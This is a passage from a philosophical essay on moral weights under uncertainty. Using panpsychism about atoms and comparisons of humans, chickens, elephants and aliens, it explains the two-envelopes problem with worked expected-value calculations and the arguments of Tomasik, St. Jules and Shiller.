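Gottlieb and Fischer's practical conclusion rests on this last point. Even if electrons matter a great deal and people can change how well electrons' lives go, nobody can predict whether a given change is for the better. Gottlieb and Fischer accept that we know in the abstract what is bad for electrons, since if pain is bad for eagles, it is bad for electrons too. But we have no idea what causes pain in an electron. If eels kept away from one another, biologists could use evolution and physiology to infer that eels dislike being close together.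 Electrons also keep apart, but physicists have no similar basis for inferring what electrons dislike. We have a better idea of what harms or benefits plants.

A further difficulty is that cooling a gas might not affect its particles' welfare. Gottlieb and Fischer cite the philosopher Pat Lewtas, who argues that electrons have their experiences continuously because fundamental things have all their non-relational properties continuously, as an electron has its mass. If an electron's experiences are also as unchanging as its mass, cooling the gas would alter just the electron's motion, and only creating or destroying particles could affect welfare.

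Morozov suggests that we should be cautious about what we do to particles if they might have valenced experiences, just as we should with a slime that might feel pain. But caution requires a safe option, such as leaving the slime alone. The atoms in a gas will go on colliding even if we leave them alone, and if collisions are as likely to be bad for atoms as good, holding back is no safer than interfering.

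We can more easily tell what would help a larger subject. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, argues that panpsychists should expect conscious subjects to exist inside human brains. He presents a letter from his own visual cortex, "Vincent", who complains of having to process images day and night. Vincent is frustrated rather than in pain, but he thinks a sophisticated mind deserves freedom and its own body. He adds that circuits for pain or nausea are probably worse off.

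Panpsychists could reply that only particles and whole animals are subjects, but Coleman finds this arbitrary. The human visual cortex has four to six billion neurons. On Vincent's figures, a cat's whole brain has 300 million, so a rule that excluded Vincent for being too simple would also exclude cats.

Vincent's complaint is persuasive partly because Coleman gives him language and a good knowledge of human life. A visual cortex that only detected edges and colours might not miss freedom, and Coleman accepts that Vincent may be mistaken about exactly what he is. A pain circuit is a simpler case, since whatever relieves the person's pain probably helps the circuit too. Subjects like these could give us reasons to act, though often the same reasons we already have to help the person. In the foundation's comparison, they would also add to the moral weight of organised minds but not to that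 of the gas.

### When help and harm cancel out

Tomasik considered the problem of the unknown sign in a 2006 email, soon after he first read about panpsychism. He wondered whether even a small probability that matter is conscious would dominate his calculations. He suggested in reply that the expected change in a rock's welfare from anything we do is zero, because we have no idea what it is like to be a rock. A commenter called Arepo later made a similar point on Felicifia, an online forum.

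The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose for the moment that the foundation knows how strongly a collision affects the atoms involved, but not whether it is good or bad for them. Let w be the size of the effect, measured in improved hours for a simulated person, and let p be the probability that it is bad. If a good effect would be as large as a bad one, the expected value of preventing N collisions is

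N × w × (2p − 1).

If p is exactly 50%, the last factor is zero, and so is the product, whether N is 10³⁰ or 10⁸⁰. The foundation should help the simulated people. But a slight departure from 50% can reverse this. For 10³⁰ collisions, cooling the gas equals the thousand improved hours at these probabilities:

| Size of one collision's effect (improved hours) | Total at stake (improved hours) | Probability that collisions are bad at which the options tie |
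|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁷ | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1,000,000 | 50.05% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10,000,000,000 | 50.000005% |

Nobody can distinguish a 50.000005% chance that collisions are bad from a 50% chance. If the probability were slightly below 50%, the foundation would have a reason to heat the gas and cause more collisions. So the cancellation reply requires an exact balance, which is hard to justify when we know so little. But anyone who rejects the reply needs a reason to think collisions are more likely to be bad than good, or the reverse.

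Tomasik gives two answers to the reply. One is that even a little more reflection might reveal that happiness and suffering are not perfectly balanced in physical systems. He suspects that people stop thinking about the question early because they do not want to spend their lives helping atoms. A tie on today's evidence may indeed not last, but future reasons could point either way, so the possibility of finding them does not move the probability away from 50% now. Tomasik thinks suffering is about as likely to outweigh happiness in physics as the reverse, because he expects processes that resemble avoidance and processes that resemble seeking to roughly balance.

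The possibility of finding such reasons does support research. Suppose that w is 10⁻²⁴ and that a study has a 1% chance of revealing whether collisions are good or bad. If they are bad, the foundation cools the gas and gains a million improved hours. If they are good, it helps the simulated people as before. The chance of switching to cooling the gas is worth about 5,000 improved hours, five times the value of helping the simulated people.

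Gottlieb and Fischer reply that the chance of learning anything about electron welfare is extremely small, because nobody knows how to begin, and that only a controversial maximising rule would require us to try. In the example, a one-in-a-billion chance of success makes the study worth less than two seconds of improved experience. Larger stakes would raise the study's value, so their reply also depends on the view that a tiny probability of enormous value shouldn't determine what we do.

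Tomasik's other answer is that some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, so the good and bad possibilities do not cancel even if they are equally likely. If suffering counts twice as much as the same amount of happiness, a collision with an even chance of being good or bad has an expected value of ½ × w − ½ × 2w = −w/2. If w is 10⁻²⁴, preventing 10³⁰ collisions is worth 500,000 improved hours. This answer is better than the appeal to reflection because it does not require knowing what is good or bad for atoms.

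But it works only if the foundation can reduce the total amount of experience. If cooling replaces the atoms' experiences with others that are just as intense and just as uncertain, the expected value stays at −w/2 per experience, so nothing improves. Pair annihilation may have the same problem, because it produces photons, which are also fundamental particles and would also be subjects for a Russellian panpsychist. And if the amount of experience in matter tracks energy, which is conserved, the total cannot fall.

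## How does the expected-value argument for intelligent computation run, and why can it be reversed?

Suppose the foundation has somehow learned that collisions are bad for atoms and that cooling the gas would reduce the total amount of bad experience in the world. It still does not know how bad a collision is compared with how good one improved hour is for a simulated person. A tempting approach is to find the answer that would make the choice matter most and act as if it were true.

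### Two opposite wagers

Brian Tomasik sets out the argument for prioritising physical processes in an essay at Reducing Suffering on uncertainty about moral weights. If basic physical processes matter, the universe contains vastly more suffering than if they don't, because particles so greatly outnumber minds, and anything the foundation could do about particles would be vastly more important. On this argument, the foundation should act as though particles matter, even if they probably don't. In his 2006 email, Tomasik supposed that only chunks of matter bigger than about 1,000 cubic centimetres were conscious, and concluded that non-living consciousness would still exceed living consciousness by many orders of magnitude.

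The expected-value argument for intelligent computation assumes that such computation matters either very little compared with physics or vastly more. If it matters vastly more, the foundation can do far more good by helping minds than it could if it mattered very little. The argument concludes that the foundation should therefore act as though intelligent computation dominates.

Tomasik presents this second argument alongside the first to show that neither works, since they have the same form but opposite conclusions. Both are Pascalian wagers, in which a very small probability of enormous value determines what one should do.

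The pair grew out of a discussion about insects. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, a post on Felicifia, supposed that insects have a 10% chance of being sentient and that, if they are, they suffer a thousandth as intensely as humans. The world's insects, which he then put at 10¹⁸, would count for as much as 10¹⁴ humans. But he thought a careful reasoner would not settle on a thousandth. If there is a 20% chance that insects suffer at least half as much as humans, the expected ratio is at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is a hundred times larger. (The post calls 0.1 an upper bound, but it is a lower one.)

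In 2009, forum member DanielLC pointed out to Tomasik that this reasoning can be reversed. Humans might matter about as much as insects or far more, and if they matter far more, more is at stake in helping humans. In 2013, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested to Tomasik that the two arguments resembled the two envelopes problem.

### The two-envelopes problem

Someone puts money into one envelope and twice as much into another, then shuffles them. A player picks envelope A and, before opening it, may switch to envelope B. Call the amount in A x. Envelope B holds either 2x or x/2, and each is equally likely, so B seems to be worth

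½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 1.25x.

The player should apparently switch. But once she holds B, by the same reasoning she should switch back. She knows nothing that distinguishes the envelopes, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) separates several versions of the argument. The relevant one treats x as a unit of measurement. Ackermans accepts that the expected value of B divided by A is 1.25, but it doesn't follow that the player should switch, because x stands for a different amount of money in each case.

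*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* (Shiller, 2024) gives an example in which the envelopes hold $10 and $20, and x is the amount in the player's envelope. If she holds the $10, switching gains her x, or $10. If she holds the $20, switching loses her half of x, which is also $10. Measured in x, the gain looks twice as large as the loss only because x is twice as large when she loses.

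Some ratio arguments are sound. If the player measures both amounts as shares of the total, each envelope holds either one third or two thirds of it, so each has an expected share of one half. Ackermans proves that this kind of calculation is safe if the possibilities can be divided into cases within which the ratios are constant, and the unit has the same finite expected value in every case. The total meets this condition because it is the same on average whether A or B is the fuller envelope, but the amount in A does not. The unit does not have to be perfectly constant. The dollar's value changes too, and calculating in dollars usually does no harm.

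When the uncertainty is wide, the error can be enormous. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two charitable programmes, each of which independently produces either 1 or 1,000 units of value per dollar with equal probability. The expected ratio of the second to the first is

¼ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1/1,000 ≈ 250.5.

The programmes have identical prospects, so the expected difference between them is zero. A donor who relied on the ratio would move all her money from the first programme to the second, and could then use the same ratio to justify moving it back. Estimates of an atom's moral weight vary by far more than a factor of 1,000.

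### Two elephants and one human

In Tomasik's moral version of the puzzle, two elephants and one human are about to suffer some temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and there is time to press only one. Tomasik gives a 50% probability to counting every animal equally and 50% to weighting animals by their number of neurons. He assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. This figure comes from an old count that he now knows is wrong, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans by a better estimate, but he keeps it so that the example still works.

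| What is valued, and in which unit | If all animals count equally | If weight follows neurons | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing two elephants, where sparing the human is 1 | 2 | ½ | 5/4 |
| Sparing the human, where sparing two elephants is 1 | ½ | 2 | 5/4 |

Someone about to press the button that spares the human calculates that the elephants have 5/4 the expected value of the human, so she moves to the button that spares the elephants. She then calculates that the human has 5/4 the expected value of the elephants, which gives her the same reason to switch back.

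In this case, the choice of unit changes the answer only if p, the probability that all animals count equally, is between one third and two thirds. Calculating in human units favors sparing the elephants when p is above one third, and calculating in elephant units favors sparing the human when p is below two thirds. Someone who was 80% sure that all animals count equally would spare the elephants in either unit.

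### Five billion to one, both ways

The foundation's odds hardly matter, because the possible exchange rates are so far apart. Let q be the total moral weight of the 10³⁰ collisions divided by the total moral weight of the thousand improved hours. Suppose q is equally likely to be 10¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰. One collision then has either 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻³⁷ times the moral weight of one improved hour.

In computation units, the improved hours are worth 1 and the collisions are worth q. The expected value of preventing the collisions is

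E[q] = ½ × 10¹⁰ + ½ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁹.

In physics units, the collisions are worth 1 and the improved hours are worth 1/q. Since 1/q is also equally likely to be 10¹⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰, E[1/q] is about 5 × 10⁹. The foundation should cool the gas if it calculates in computation units but help the simulated people if it calculates in physics units, and in each case the recommended purchase has about five billion times the expected value of the other.

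This happens because an average of ratios does not turn upside down when the ratios do. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, notes that the two expected ratios are inverses of each other only if the ratio is constant. To see why, suppose that q has the value a with probability p and the value b with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out gives

E[q] × E[1/q] = [pa + (1 − p)b] × [p/a + (1 − p)/b] = 1 + p(1 − p)(a − b)²/(ab).

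The last term is never negative, so the product is at least 1. It equals 1 only if a and b are the same or one of them is certain. The two expectations can therefore both be above 1, but they cannot both be below it. In the foundation's case, their product is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same lower limit when q can take more than two positive values.

Let p be the probability that q is 10¹⁰. Physics has the higher expected value in computation units if p is above roughly one in ten billion. Computation has the higher expected value in physics units if 1 − p is above roughly one in ten billion. Almost any credence meets both conditions, so the choice of units determines which ranks higher. Even if the foundation were 99% sure that the collisions outweigh the improved hours ten billion to one, the expected value of the improved hours in physics units would still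 be a hundred million times that of the collisions.

The same reasoning extends to extreme ratios. Tomasik notes that someone who bets on big brains mattering more than small ones should also consider that moral weight might grow with the square of the number of neurons, exponentially, or even faster. On the most extreme of these hypotheses, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would outweigh all other humans combined, and even the largest living animals would matter negligibly compared with a tiny chance of affecting an astronomically large mind. The argument for intelligent computation has the same weakness. If the foundation gave a one-in-a-million probability to q being 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that hypothesis alone would raise the expected value of the improved hours to 10⁹⁴ in physics units and make its other estimates irrelevant. An equally unlikely hypothesis that q is 10¹⁰⁰ would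 raise the expected value of physics just as much in computation units.

### The number that decides

The two calculations use the same probabilities and possible exchange rates, but they compare value across the two hypotheses differently.

Start in computation units. If q is 10¹⁰, the improved hours are worth 1 and the collisions 10¹⁰. If q is 10⁻¹⁰, the improved hours are again worth 1 and the collisions 10⁻¹⁰. Now multiply both values under the second hypothesis by a positive number k. This leaves the exchange rate under that hypothesis as it was, because the collisions still count for 10⁻¹⁰ of the improved hours. But the expected values become

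improved hours: ½ × (1 + k)

collisions: ½ × (10¹⁰ + k × 10⁻¹⁰).

The two are equal when k is 10¹⁰. The foundation should cool the gas if k is lower and help the simulated people if k is higher.

| k | Expected value of the improved hours | Expected value of preventing the collisions | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (computation units) | 1 | 5 × 10⁹ | Cooling the gas |
| 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ | Tie |
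| 10²⁰ (equivalent to physics units) | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ | Helping the simulated people |

When k is 1, an improved hour is worth the same whether or not collisions matter much. The hypotheses differ only in how much a collision is worth, so more is at stake if physics matters. When k is 10²⁰, a collision is worth the same under both hypotheses, but an improved hour is worth 10²⁰ times as much under one as under the other, so more is at stake if computation matters.

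The argument for physics therefore rests on the unstated premise that the value of minds stays fixed while the value of matter varies, and the argument for intelligent computation rests on the reverse. The arithmetic does not support either premise, though many people will find the first more natural, perhaps because they know first-hand what an hour of human experience is like.

Changing the probabilities matters much less than changing the units. If p is the probability that q is 10¹⁰, the tie comes at k = 10¹⁰ × p/(1 − p). Moving from even odds to 99% confidence in physics raises this threshold about a hundredfold, while moving from computation units to physics units changes k by a factor of 10²⁰. The foundation's answer could therefore still depend almost entirely on k, even after years of work on estimating p.

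### If a collision may weigh nothing at all

Many people would give some probability to an atom having no moral weight. Suppose, then, that q is equally likely to be 10¹⁰ or 0.

In computation units almost nothing changes, and the collisions still have an expected value of 5 × 10⁹. In physics units the value of the improved hours can no longer be calculated, because that now requires dividing by zero. Tomasik says that, with physics as the baseline and panpsychism false, human sentience matters infinitely more. St. Jules discusses the same problem for chickens, which might have no moral weight. If chickens are the unit, the expected weights of humans and all other animals are infinite or undefined. He thinks such a unit would be useless for guiding action.

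A possible zero means that a collision cannot serve as the unit, but the infinity does not show that computation wins, and the breakdown is not a reason to keep to computation units. With the multiplier k, the improved hours are worth 1 under the first hypothesis and k under the second, while the collisions are worth 10¹⁰ under the first and 0 under the second. The tie now comes at k = 10¹⁰ − 1, almost the same value as before. The foundation still has to decide how much an improved hour is worth if collisions count for nothing, compared with how much it is worth if they count for a great deal.

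### One standard of value or two?

Sometimes k has a right answer. Tomasik thinks this depends on whether the uncertainty is factual or moral.

He first imagines someone with a single utility function, which measures happiness by how many neurons fire each second in certain pleasure centres of the brain. She can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute, after which they painlessly vanish. She has studied human brains and knows that the human scores 1. She knows less about elephants and thinks the pair is equally likely to score ½ or 2. Switching from the human to the elephants would lose ½ or gain 1, an expected gain of 0.25, and switching back has an expected loss of 0.25. She should therefore create the elephants, and no puzzle remains. The reversed calculation fails for the same reason as in the envelopes case, since "the happiness of two elephants" is not a fixed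 amount.

She could not have worked this out from the ratios alone. If she had known the elephants' score and been unsure of the human's, the same ratios would have favoured the human. Shiller gives the example of an oracle who reveals that a donation to a tuberculosis charity is worth either ten times or half as much as the same donation to a charity that removes lead. If the donor is sure how good the tuberculosis charity is and calls its value 1, the lead charity is worth 0.1 or 2, an average of 1.05. If she is sure about the lead charity instead, the tuberculosis charity is worth 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25. She needs to know which of her estimates the news should change, and she can investigate this because it is a question about the charities.

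When the uncertainty is between two utility functions, Tomasik finds no fact to investigate. Suppose the first function values two elephants at half a human and the second values them at twice a human. If each function scores the human at 1 and has a 50% probability, the elephants have an expected value of 1.25 and the human 1. Multiplying every number in the first function by 1,000 would not change the choices it recommends, just as Jill still prescribed drug A after multiplying her numbers by ten. But it would raise the human's expected value to 500.5 and the elephants' to only 251. The choices that each function recommends on its own therefore can't show which scale is correct.

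Tomasik compares this with the old problem of measuring one person's gains against another's. We can know exactly what Ann and Bob each prefer, and by what relative margins, without knowing whether Ann's wishes are stronger than Bob's. Two moral views held by one person can be just as hard to compare. He says the problem is easy to miss with moral weights because the rival views look alike. Averaging seems harmless when both views are utilitarian and disagree only about a number, though nobody expects a simple average to settle a dispute between a utilitarian and someone who thinks lying is always wrong.

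The same problem arises in moral questions that don't involve comparing species. Tomasik describes a man called Jim, who has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian scores his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A negative-leaning utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one, and she could express that same view as either +10 and −100 or +0.1 and −1. If the two utilitarians' views are averaged evenly, Jim's life comes out bad (−40.5) with her first pair of numbers and good (+4.05) with her second.

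The choice of unit can also change the result without reversing the ranking. Someone who is evenly split between counting a chicken as two thirds of a human and counting it as a tenth might say that a chicken is worth 0.38 of a human in expectation. Tomasik gives this as an example of what to avoid. If she takes the chicken as her unit instead, a human is worth 1.5 or 10 chickens, an average of 5.75, so a chicken is worth only about 0.17 of a human. Both calculations value a human above a chicken, so she might not notice that changing the unit more than halved the chicken's value. Tomasik advises averaging over weights only when the uncertainty is about facts. When it is about values, he prefers a bargain between the competing views.

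It therefore matters which kind of uncertainty the foundation has about atoms. Tomasik thinks it is moral uncertainty. He takes the same view of brains in Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant*, where he says that how much consciousness a brain contains depends on a measure that people choose. If he is right, two people who know everything about atoms could assign them different weights without either being mistaken, and k would be arbitrary.

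Someone who thinks experience is a real quantity, present in particles to some definite degree or not at all, can reject this. She thinks there is a single utility function, the total amount of good and bad experience, and that k is a real ratio. It is the amount of experience in an improved hour if collisions contain almost none, divided by the amount in an improved hour if they contain a great deal. Even if she has no idea how to measure either amount, her two calculations express different beliefs about the world, and at most one matches what she believes.

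Some people think more is at stake under one moral view than under another. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives an example with two equally likely possibilities. If only pleasure and pain matter, global health work produces 1 unit of value and animal welfare work produces 500. If other things matter too, such as people's desire to live, global health work produces 1,000 units and animal welfare work produces 1. Health work then has the higher expected value, 500.5 units to 250.5, even though the expected ratio of animal welfare to health is about 250. The example rightly counts against donors who consider only the possibility that favours animals. But the calculation assumes that health work is worth 1,000 times as much under the second view as under the first. If Tomasik is right, that figure expresses a choice of scale. A defender would have to explain what it means for saving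 a life to matter a thousand times more on a view that values the desire to live than on one that values only pleasure and pain.

### Why a fixed exchange rate escapes

The argument from the number of atoms avoids the two-envelopes problem because it fixes an atom's weight in advance. Tomasik points out that the problem arises only from averaging over different exchange rates. With a single rate, multiplying every value by k changes both sides of the comparison equally.

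Even great uncertainty about the physics does not bring the problem back. Suppose the foundation has settled on a weight of 10⁻²⁷ of an improved hour per collision but does not know whether the cooling would prevent 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰ collisions, and considers the two equally likely. Then q is equally likely to be 10⁻¹⁰ or 10¹⁰, exactly as before, but now the foundation should clearly cool the gas. The expected value of preventing the collisions is about 5 × 10¹² improved hours, against 1,000 for the alternative. Measured in collisions, it is about 5 × 10³⁹ against 10³⁰. The ratio is five billion to one in both units because an improved hour always equals 10²⁷ collisions.

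If the foundation knew the number of collisions but was equally unsure how many simulated people it could help, the same probabilities for q would favour the simulated people. So the foundation can't decide from the probabilities for q alone. It also has to know why q is uncertain, and it has a common unit only if the uncertainty is about facts.

Valuing both minds and matter does not supply a common unit either. Tomasik considers valuing a brain as f(s) + w, where f(s) depends on the brain's size and w is a fixed amount for being a whole organism. There is no puzzle if w is known. But suppose f(s) is usually between 10 and 500, and w might be 1 or 10¹⁰⁰. The larger value of w dominates the average, so size hardly matters and one should just count organisms. Dividing the formula by w gives f(s)/w + 1, which ranks brains the same way for any given w. Now the case where w is 1 produces the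 larger numbers, and size matters a great deal. Someone who values both minds and atoms but is unsure of the moral exchange rate between them faces the same reversal within her own theory.

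## Can human experience fix the exchange rate?

The foundation's choice depends on k, the value of an improved hour if collisions hardly matter divided by its value if they matter a great deal. A natural proposal is k = 1, because an hour of human experience feels the same to the person who has it however much collisions matter. Researchers who compare people with farm animals have developed this proposal in detail.

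In a 2018 post for Open Philanthropy, a funder he co-founded, Holden Karnofsky asked how to handle uncertainty between two views about animals. On the "animal-inclusive" view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that donors can cheaply help have at least 1% of a human's moral weight, while on the "human-centric" view they have no moral weight. Karnofsky compared two ways to average over these views.

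| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One improved human life | One improved chicken life |
| If the animal-inclusive view is right | A chicken life is worth more than 0.01 | A human life is worth less than 100 |
| If the human-centric view is right | A chicken life is worth 0 | A human life is worth an astronomical number |

Under method A, anyone who gives the animal-inclusive view more than a 10% probability must value a chicken at more than 0.1% of a human. A great deal of money would then go to chickens, since Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Under method B, giving the human-centric view a 10% probability has almost the same effect as being certain of it, and the money goes to people.

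Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because it implies that more value is at stake if animals count. But he had no clear principle for preferring it, and he allowed that the two views might use units of value that nobody can convert into each other. Method A has the same form as the foundation's calculation in computation units, and method B the same form as its calculation in physics units. A principle that justified method A might therefore also imply that the foundation should cool the gas.

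### Valuing pain before explaining it

Michael St. Jules defends method A in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He was very sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023, and originally intended some of the post's arguments for a piece against them.

He starts from how people value their own experiences. Someone with a headache wants it to stop, even if she has no idea what a headache is in the brain. If she learns that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, or that pleasure depends on a different chemical system from the one she had read about, her headaches matter just as much as before. She values the experience directly, and theories of consciousness are attempts to explain it.

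St. Jules concludes that the value of human suffering should stay the same across those theories. The theories differ on how far other animals have whatever she has when her head hurts. He considers this a factual question, like how common a disease is, so method A does not require comparing rival moralities. He thinks method B makes little sense because people understand a chicken's suffering only by comparison with their own. He quotes Muehlhauser, who describes spraining his ankle at soccer, noticing nothing for five seconds and then feeling a rush of pain. Muehlhauser hopes that "whatever this is", nothing like it happens to fish.

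St. Jules compares this with a time when nobody knew whether ice was water. Suppose a person thought water was good in itself and had measured all the liquid water in the world. If she learned that ice was also water, her measurement would stay the same and she would have the ice to add to it, which would be good news. Similarly, he thinks recognising suffering in animals adds to the suffering we know of and leaves human suffering as bad as it was.

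The analogy works because "water" names one definite substance, and chemists can check whether ice consists of the same molecules. No measurement could settle whether hydrogen peroxide is similar enough to water to count as good. Whether atoms are more like ice or hydrogen peroxide depends on what consciousness is.

St. Jules also draws on the philosopher Stefan Riedener, who proposes rules for comparing the strength of reasons across moral views. One rule is that people shouldn't assume, without some explanation, that they have radically misjudged their most ordinary reasons. Relieving a person's pain is an ordinary reason, unlike sparing an atom a collision, so the foundation should hold the value of an improved hour steady and let the value of a collision vary. The rule could support a k of 1 even if the uncertainty about atoms is moral, but only as a reasonable way to proceed, not as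 a measure of how much experience an hour contains.

### Two fixed points

Shiller, who defends Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project against the two-envelopes objection, describes three difficulties that such a project must avoid. One, the pinning problem, arises when a name such as "the amount in my envelope" stands for different amounts in different possibilities. Another, the ratio incorporation problem, is that we can learn about the ratio between two values without learning which one to revise, as in his example of the tuberculosis and lead charities.

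The metric locality problem is that the numbers from two theories may not belong on one scale. Nobody can say how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. It makes more sense to ask whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess, but that question may not have an answer either.

Two fixed points are enough to convert between two scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit agree at −40, and a difference of 100 degrees Celsius is a difference of 180 degrees Fahrenheit, so every other conversion follows. The Moral Weight Project's fixed points are 0, the value of not existing as a being with welfare, and 1, the human capacity for welfare. The project's models can give different results for chickens, but they all use these two points.

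This answers all three difficulties if human welfare is constant across the models. "One human" then means the same thing in each model, learning about a ratio always changes the animal's number, and the models share a scale. Shiller argues from introspection that human welfare is constant. A pricked finger hurts the same amount however neurons relate to suffering, and someone with a migraine should feel neither better nor worse on learning the true ratio of human to chicken suffering.

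A commenter on St. Jules's post doubted that introspection can fix the exchange rate. The commenter imagined a robot that feels nothing and learns about pain by interviewing people. The robot could work out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but it would have no reason to be surprised whether God told it that the toe scored −1 or −0.001. The commenter argued that theories of welfare are in the same position because they predict only ratios.

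Suppose two theories agree on the smallest brain that can feel anything, and that a human brain has 1,000 times as many neurons. If welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has 1,000 times the welfare of the smallest feeling creature. If it is proportional to the square of that number, a human has a million times as much. Someone who holds the smallest creature's welfare fixed must think that humans matter 1,000 times more under the second theory than under the first. St. Jules would hold human welfare fixed instead, which makes the smallest creature matter 1,000 times less under the second theory. He thinks the badness of suffering is plausibly just how bad it seems to the sufferer, at least on theories that define welfare by how things feel or seem.

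The same choice arises for atoms. Panpsychists who think human experience consists of particles' experiences might find it natural to hold a particle's contribution fixed and let the human total depend on how the contributions combine. Their theory of what minds are made of would then suggest using a particle's experience as the unit, although introspection would suggest using a human's.

### Atoms measured in humans

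Neither Shiller nor St. Jules is the source of the following figures, which only illustrate how the human unit would apply to physics. Give a human a weight of 1 under every hypothesis. Suppose there is a 1% probability that each of the 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe weighs 10⁻⁶⁰, and a 99% probability that atoms weigh nothing. The expected total for the atoms is

0.01 × 10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 10¹⁸ humans.

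Since there are about 10¹⁰ people, the hydrogen counts for a hundred million times as much as humanity.

Measuring in human units also removes the argument for betting on intelligent computation. Suppose that in the 99% case an atom weighs 10⁻⁹⁰ rather than nothing. In atom units, a human then has an expected weight of about 10⁹⁰, and humanity outweighs the hydrogen by about 10²⁰ to one. In human units, the same hypothesis adds about a ten-billionth of a human to the hydrogen's total and leaves humanity's total at 10¹⁰.

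A hypothesis on which atoms matter very little can therefore at most remove their value, while one on which they matter more can raise their total without limit. If there were also a one-in-a-million chance that an atom has 10⁻⁴⁰ of a human's moral weight, that chance would add the equivalent of 10³⁴ humans to the expected total, making the original 10¹⁸ negligible.

For humanity to come out ahead, the probability that atoms matter, multiplied by their weight if they do, must be below 10⁻⁷⁰.

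| Probability that atoms matter | Weight of each atom if they do | Expected total for the hydrogen (humans) | Compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 million times as much |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 times as much |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Equal |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 10¹⁰ | Equal |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 10⁸ | A hundredth as much |

At a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰, the probability would have to fall from 1% to below one in ten billion to change the ranking. One could argue that 1% is too high. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or fundamental physics, and that common sense is an unreliable guide here, but he gives reasons to doubt that suffering is so widespread. A commenter raised a similar problem with St. Jules, mentioning insects, single cells and artificial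 minds with far greater capacities than humans. St. Jules conceded the point but attributed the problem to the rule of maximising expected value, which he doubts for separate reasons.

Using human experience as the unit doesn't settle how much the simulated people's experience is worth either. An improved hour for one of them is worth as much as a human's only if it contains the same kind of experience, so the foundation would also have to average over its uncertainty about whether it does.

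St. Jules fixes the value of the experience that a person can access and report, but he would count any other conscious systems in the brain as additional beings, so the total weight of minds could still be very large. If overlapping groups of neurons all counted separately, their number might grow exponentially with brain size, and even a small probability of this could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans. He finds that absurd and considers how to count overlapping systems a moral choice. Counting overlapping groups separately would also not clearly favour minds over matter, because a star could contain enormous numbers of overlapping groups of particles.

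### An alien with the same argument

A commenter on Shiller's post tested the human unit by imagining aliens who can reason in the same way. A human crew and an alien crew meet in space, and an accident throws one member of each crew in different directions. There is time to rescue only one, and the human is slightly closer. For simplicity, the commenter assumed that moral weight is strictly proportional to neuron count.

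The human rescuer calls a human's neuron count N. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the alien has N/10 neurons, a 50% chance that it has N and a 25% chance that it has 10N. The alien's expected count is

0.25 × 0.1N + 0.5 × N + 0.25 × 10N = 3.025N.

The human rescuer should apparently save the alien. But the alien rescuer, who starts from an alien's count P and uses the same odds, values the human at 3.025P and wants to save the human. The commenter concluded that both rescuers should notice the symmetry, value the two victims equally and save whoever is closer. The commenter added that a method which fails for aliens probably also fails for chickens and elephants.

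Shiller doesn't think the rescuers are clearly wrong. Each knows from the inside what his own kind of experience is like, so they have different evidence and may reasonably reach different conclusions. For comparison, Shiller describes a bet that costs $1 and has a 25% chance of paying $0.10, a 50% chance of paying $1 and a 25% chance of paying $10. The bet is attractive, and it should stay attractive if the payout depends on how many neurons aliens have compared with humans. Shiller asks at what point it would stop being attractive if we gradually replaced the dollars with lives.

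One answer is that the value of a dollar doesn't depend on the ratio, while the value of a human life might. The alien might have a tenth as many neurons as the human because aliens have few or because humans have many. If humans have many, more is at stake in saving the human. Shiller's comparison works if the rescuer knows how much value goes with N, but not if he knows only that N is the number he has.

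St. Jules adds that the two rescuers may not value exactly the same thing. Humans form their concept of suffering from human suffering, and aliens would form theirs from "a-suffering", which might lack some features of human suffering or have additional ones. He thinks their disagreement is no worse than one between two utilitarians with different theories of well-being. They could also agree that each will save its own crewmate, so that neither sacrifices anything to help the other's.

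Atoms cannot make such an argument. St. Jules notes that chickens presumably have no impartial view of how much human welfare matters, so method B does not represent a chicken's actual opinion. This is even clearer for a particle. But the alien case still explains why the human unit favours physics. Each rescuer favours the stranger because he is unsure only of the stranger's value. If the foundation treats human value as known and the value of atoms as highly uncertain, its calculation will tend to favour atoms for the same reason.

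### A predictable loss

Another commenter on Shiller's post used the symmetry to describe a case where someone is certain to lose money. A woman has lost all her memories, including what pain and pleasure feel like. She can benefit either a human or an alien, and she thinks the alien may be half as valuable as the human, equally valuable or twice as valuable. With no evidence about either kind of experience, she is indifferent, so she accepts a penny to benefit the human. Then she has some human experiences. Whatever they are like, she takes them as her unit, calculates that the alien has the higher expected value and pays two pennies to benefit the alien instead, for a net loss of a penny that she could have predicted from the start.

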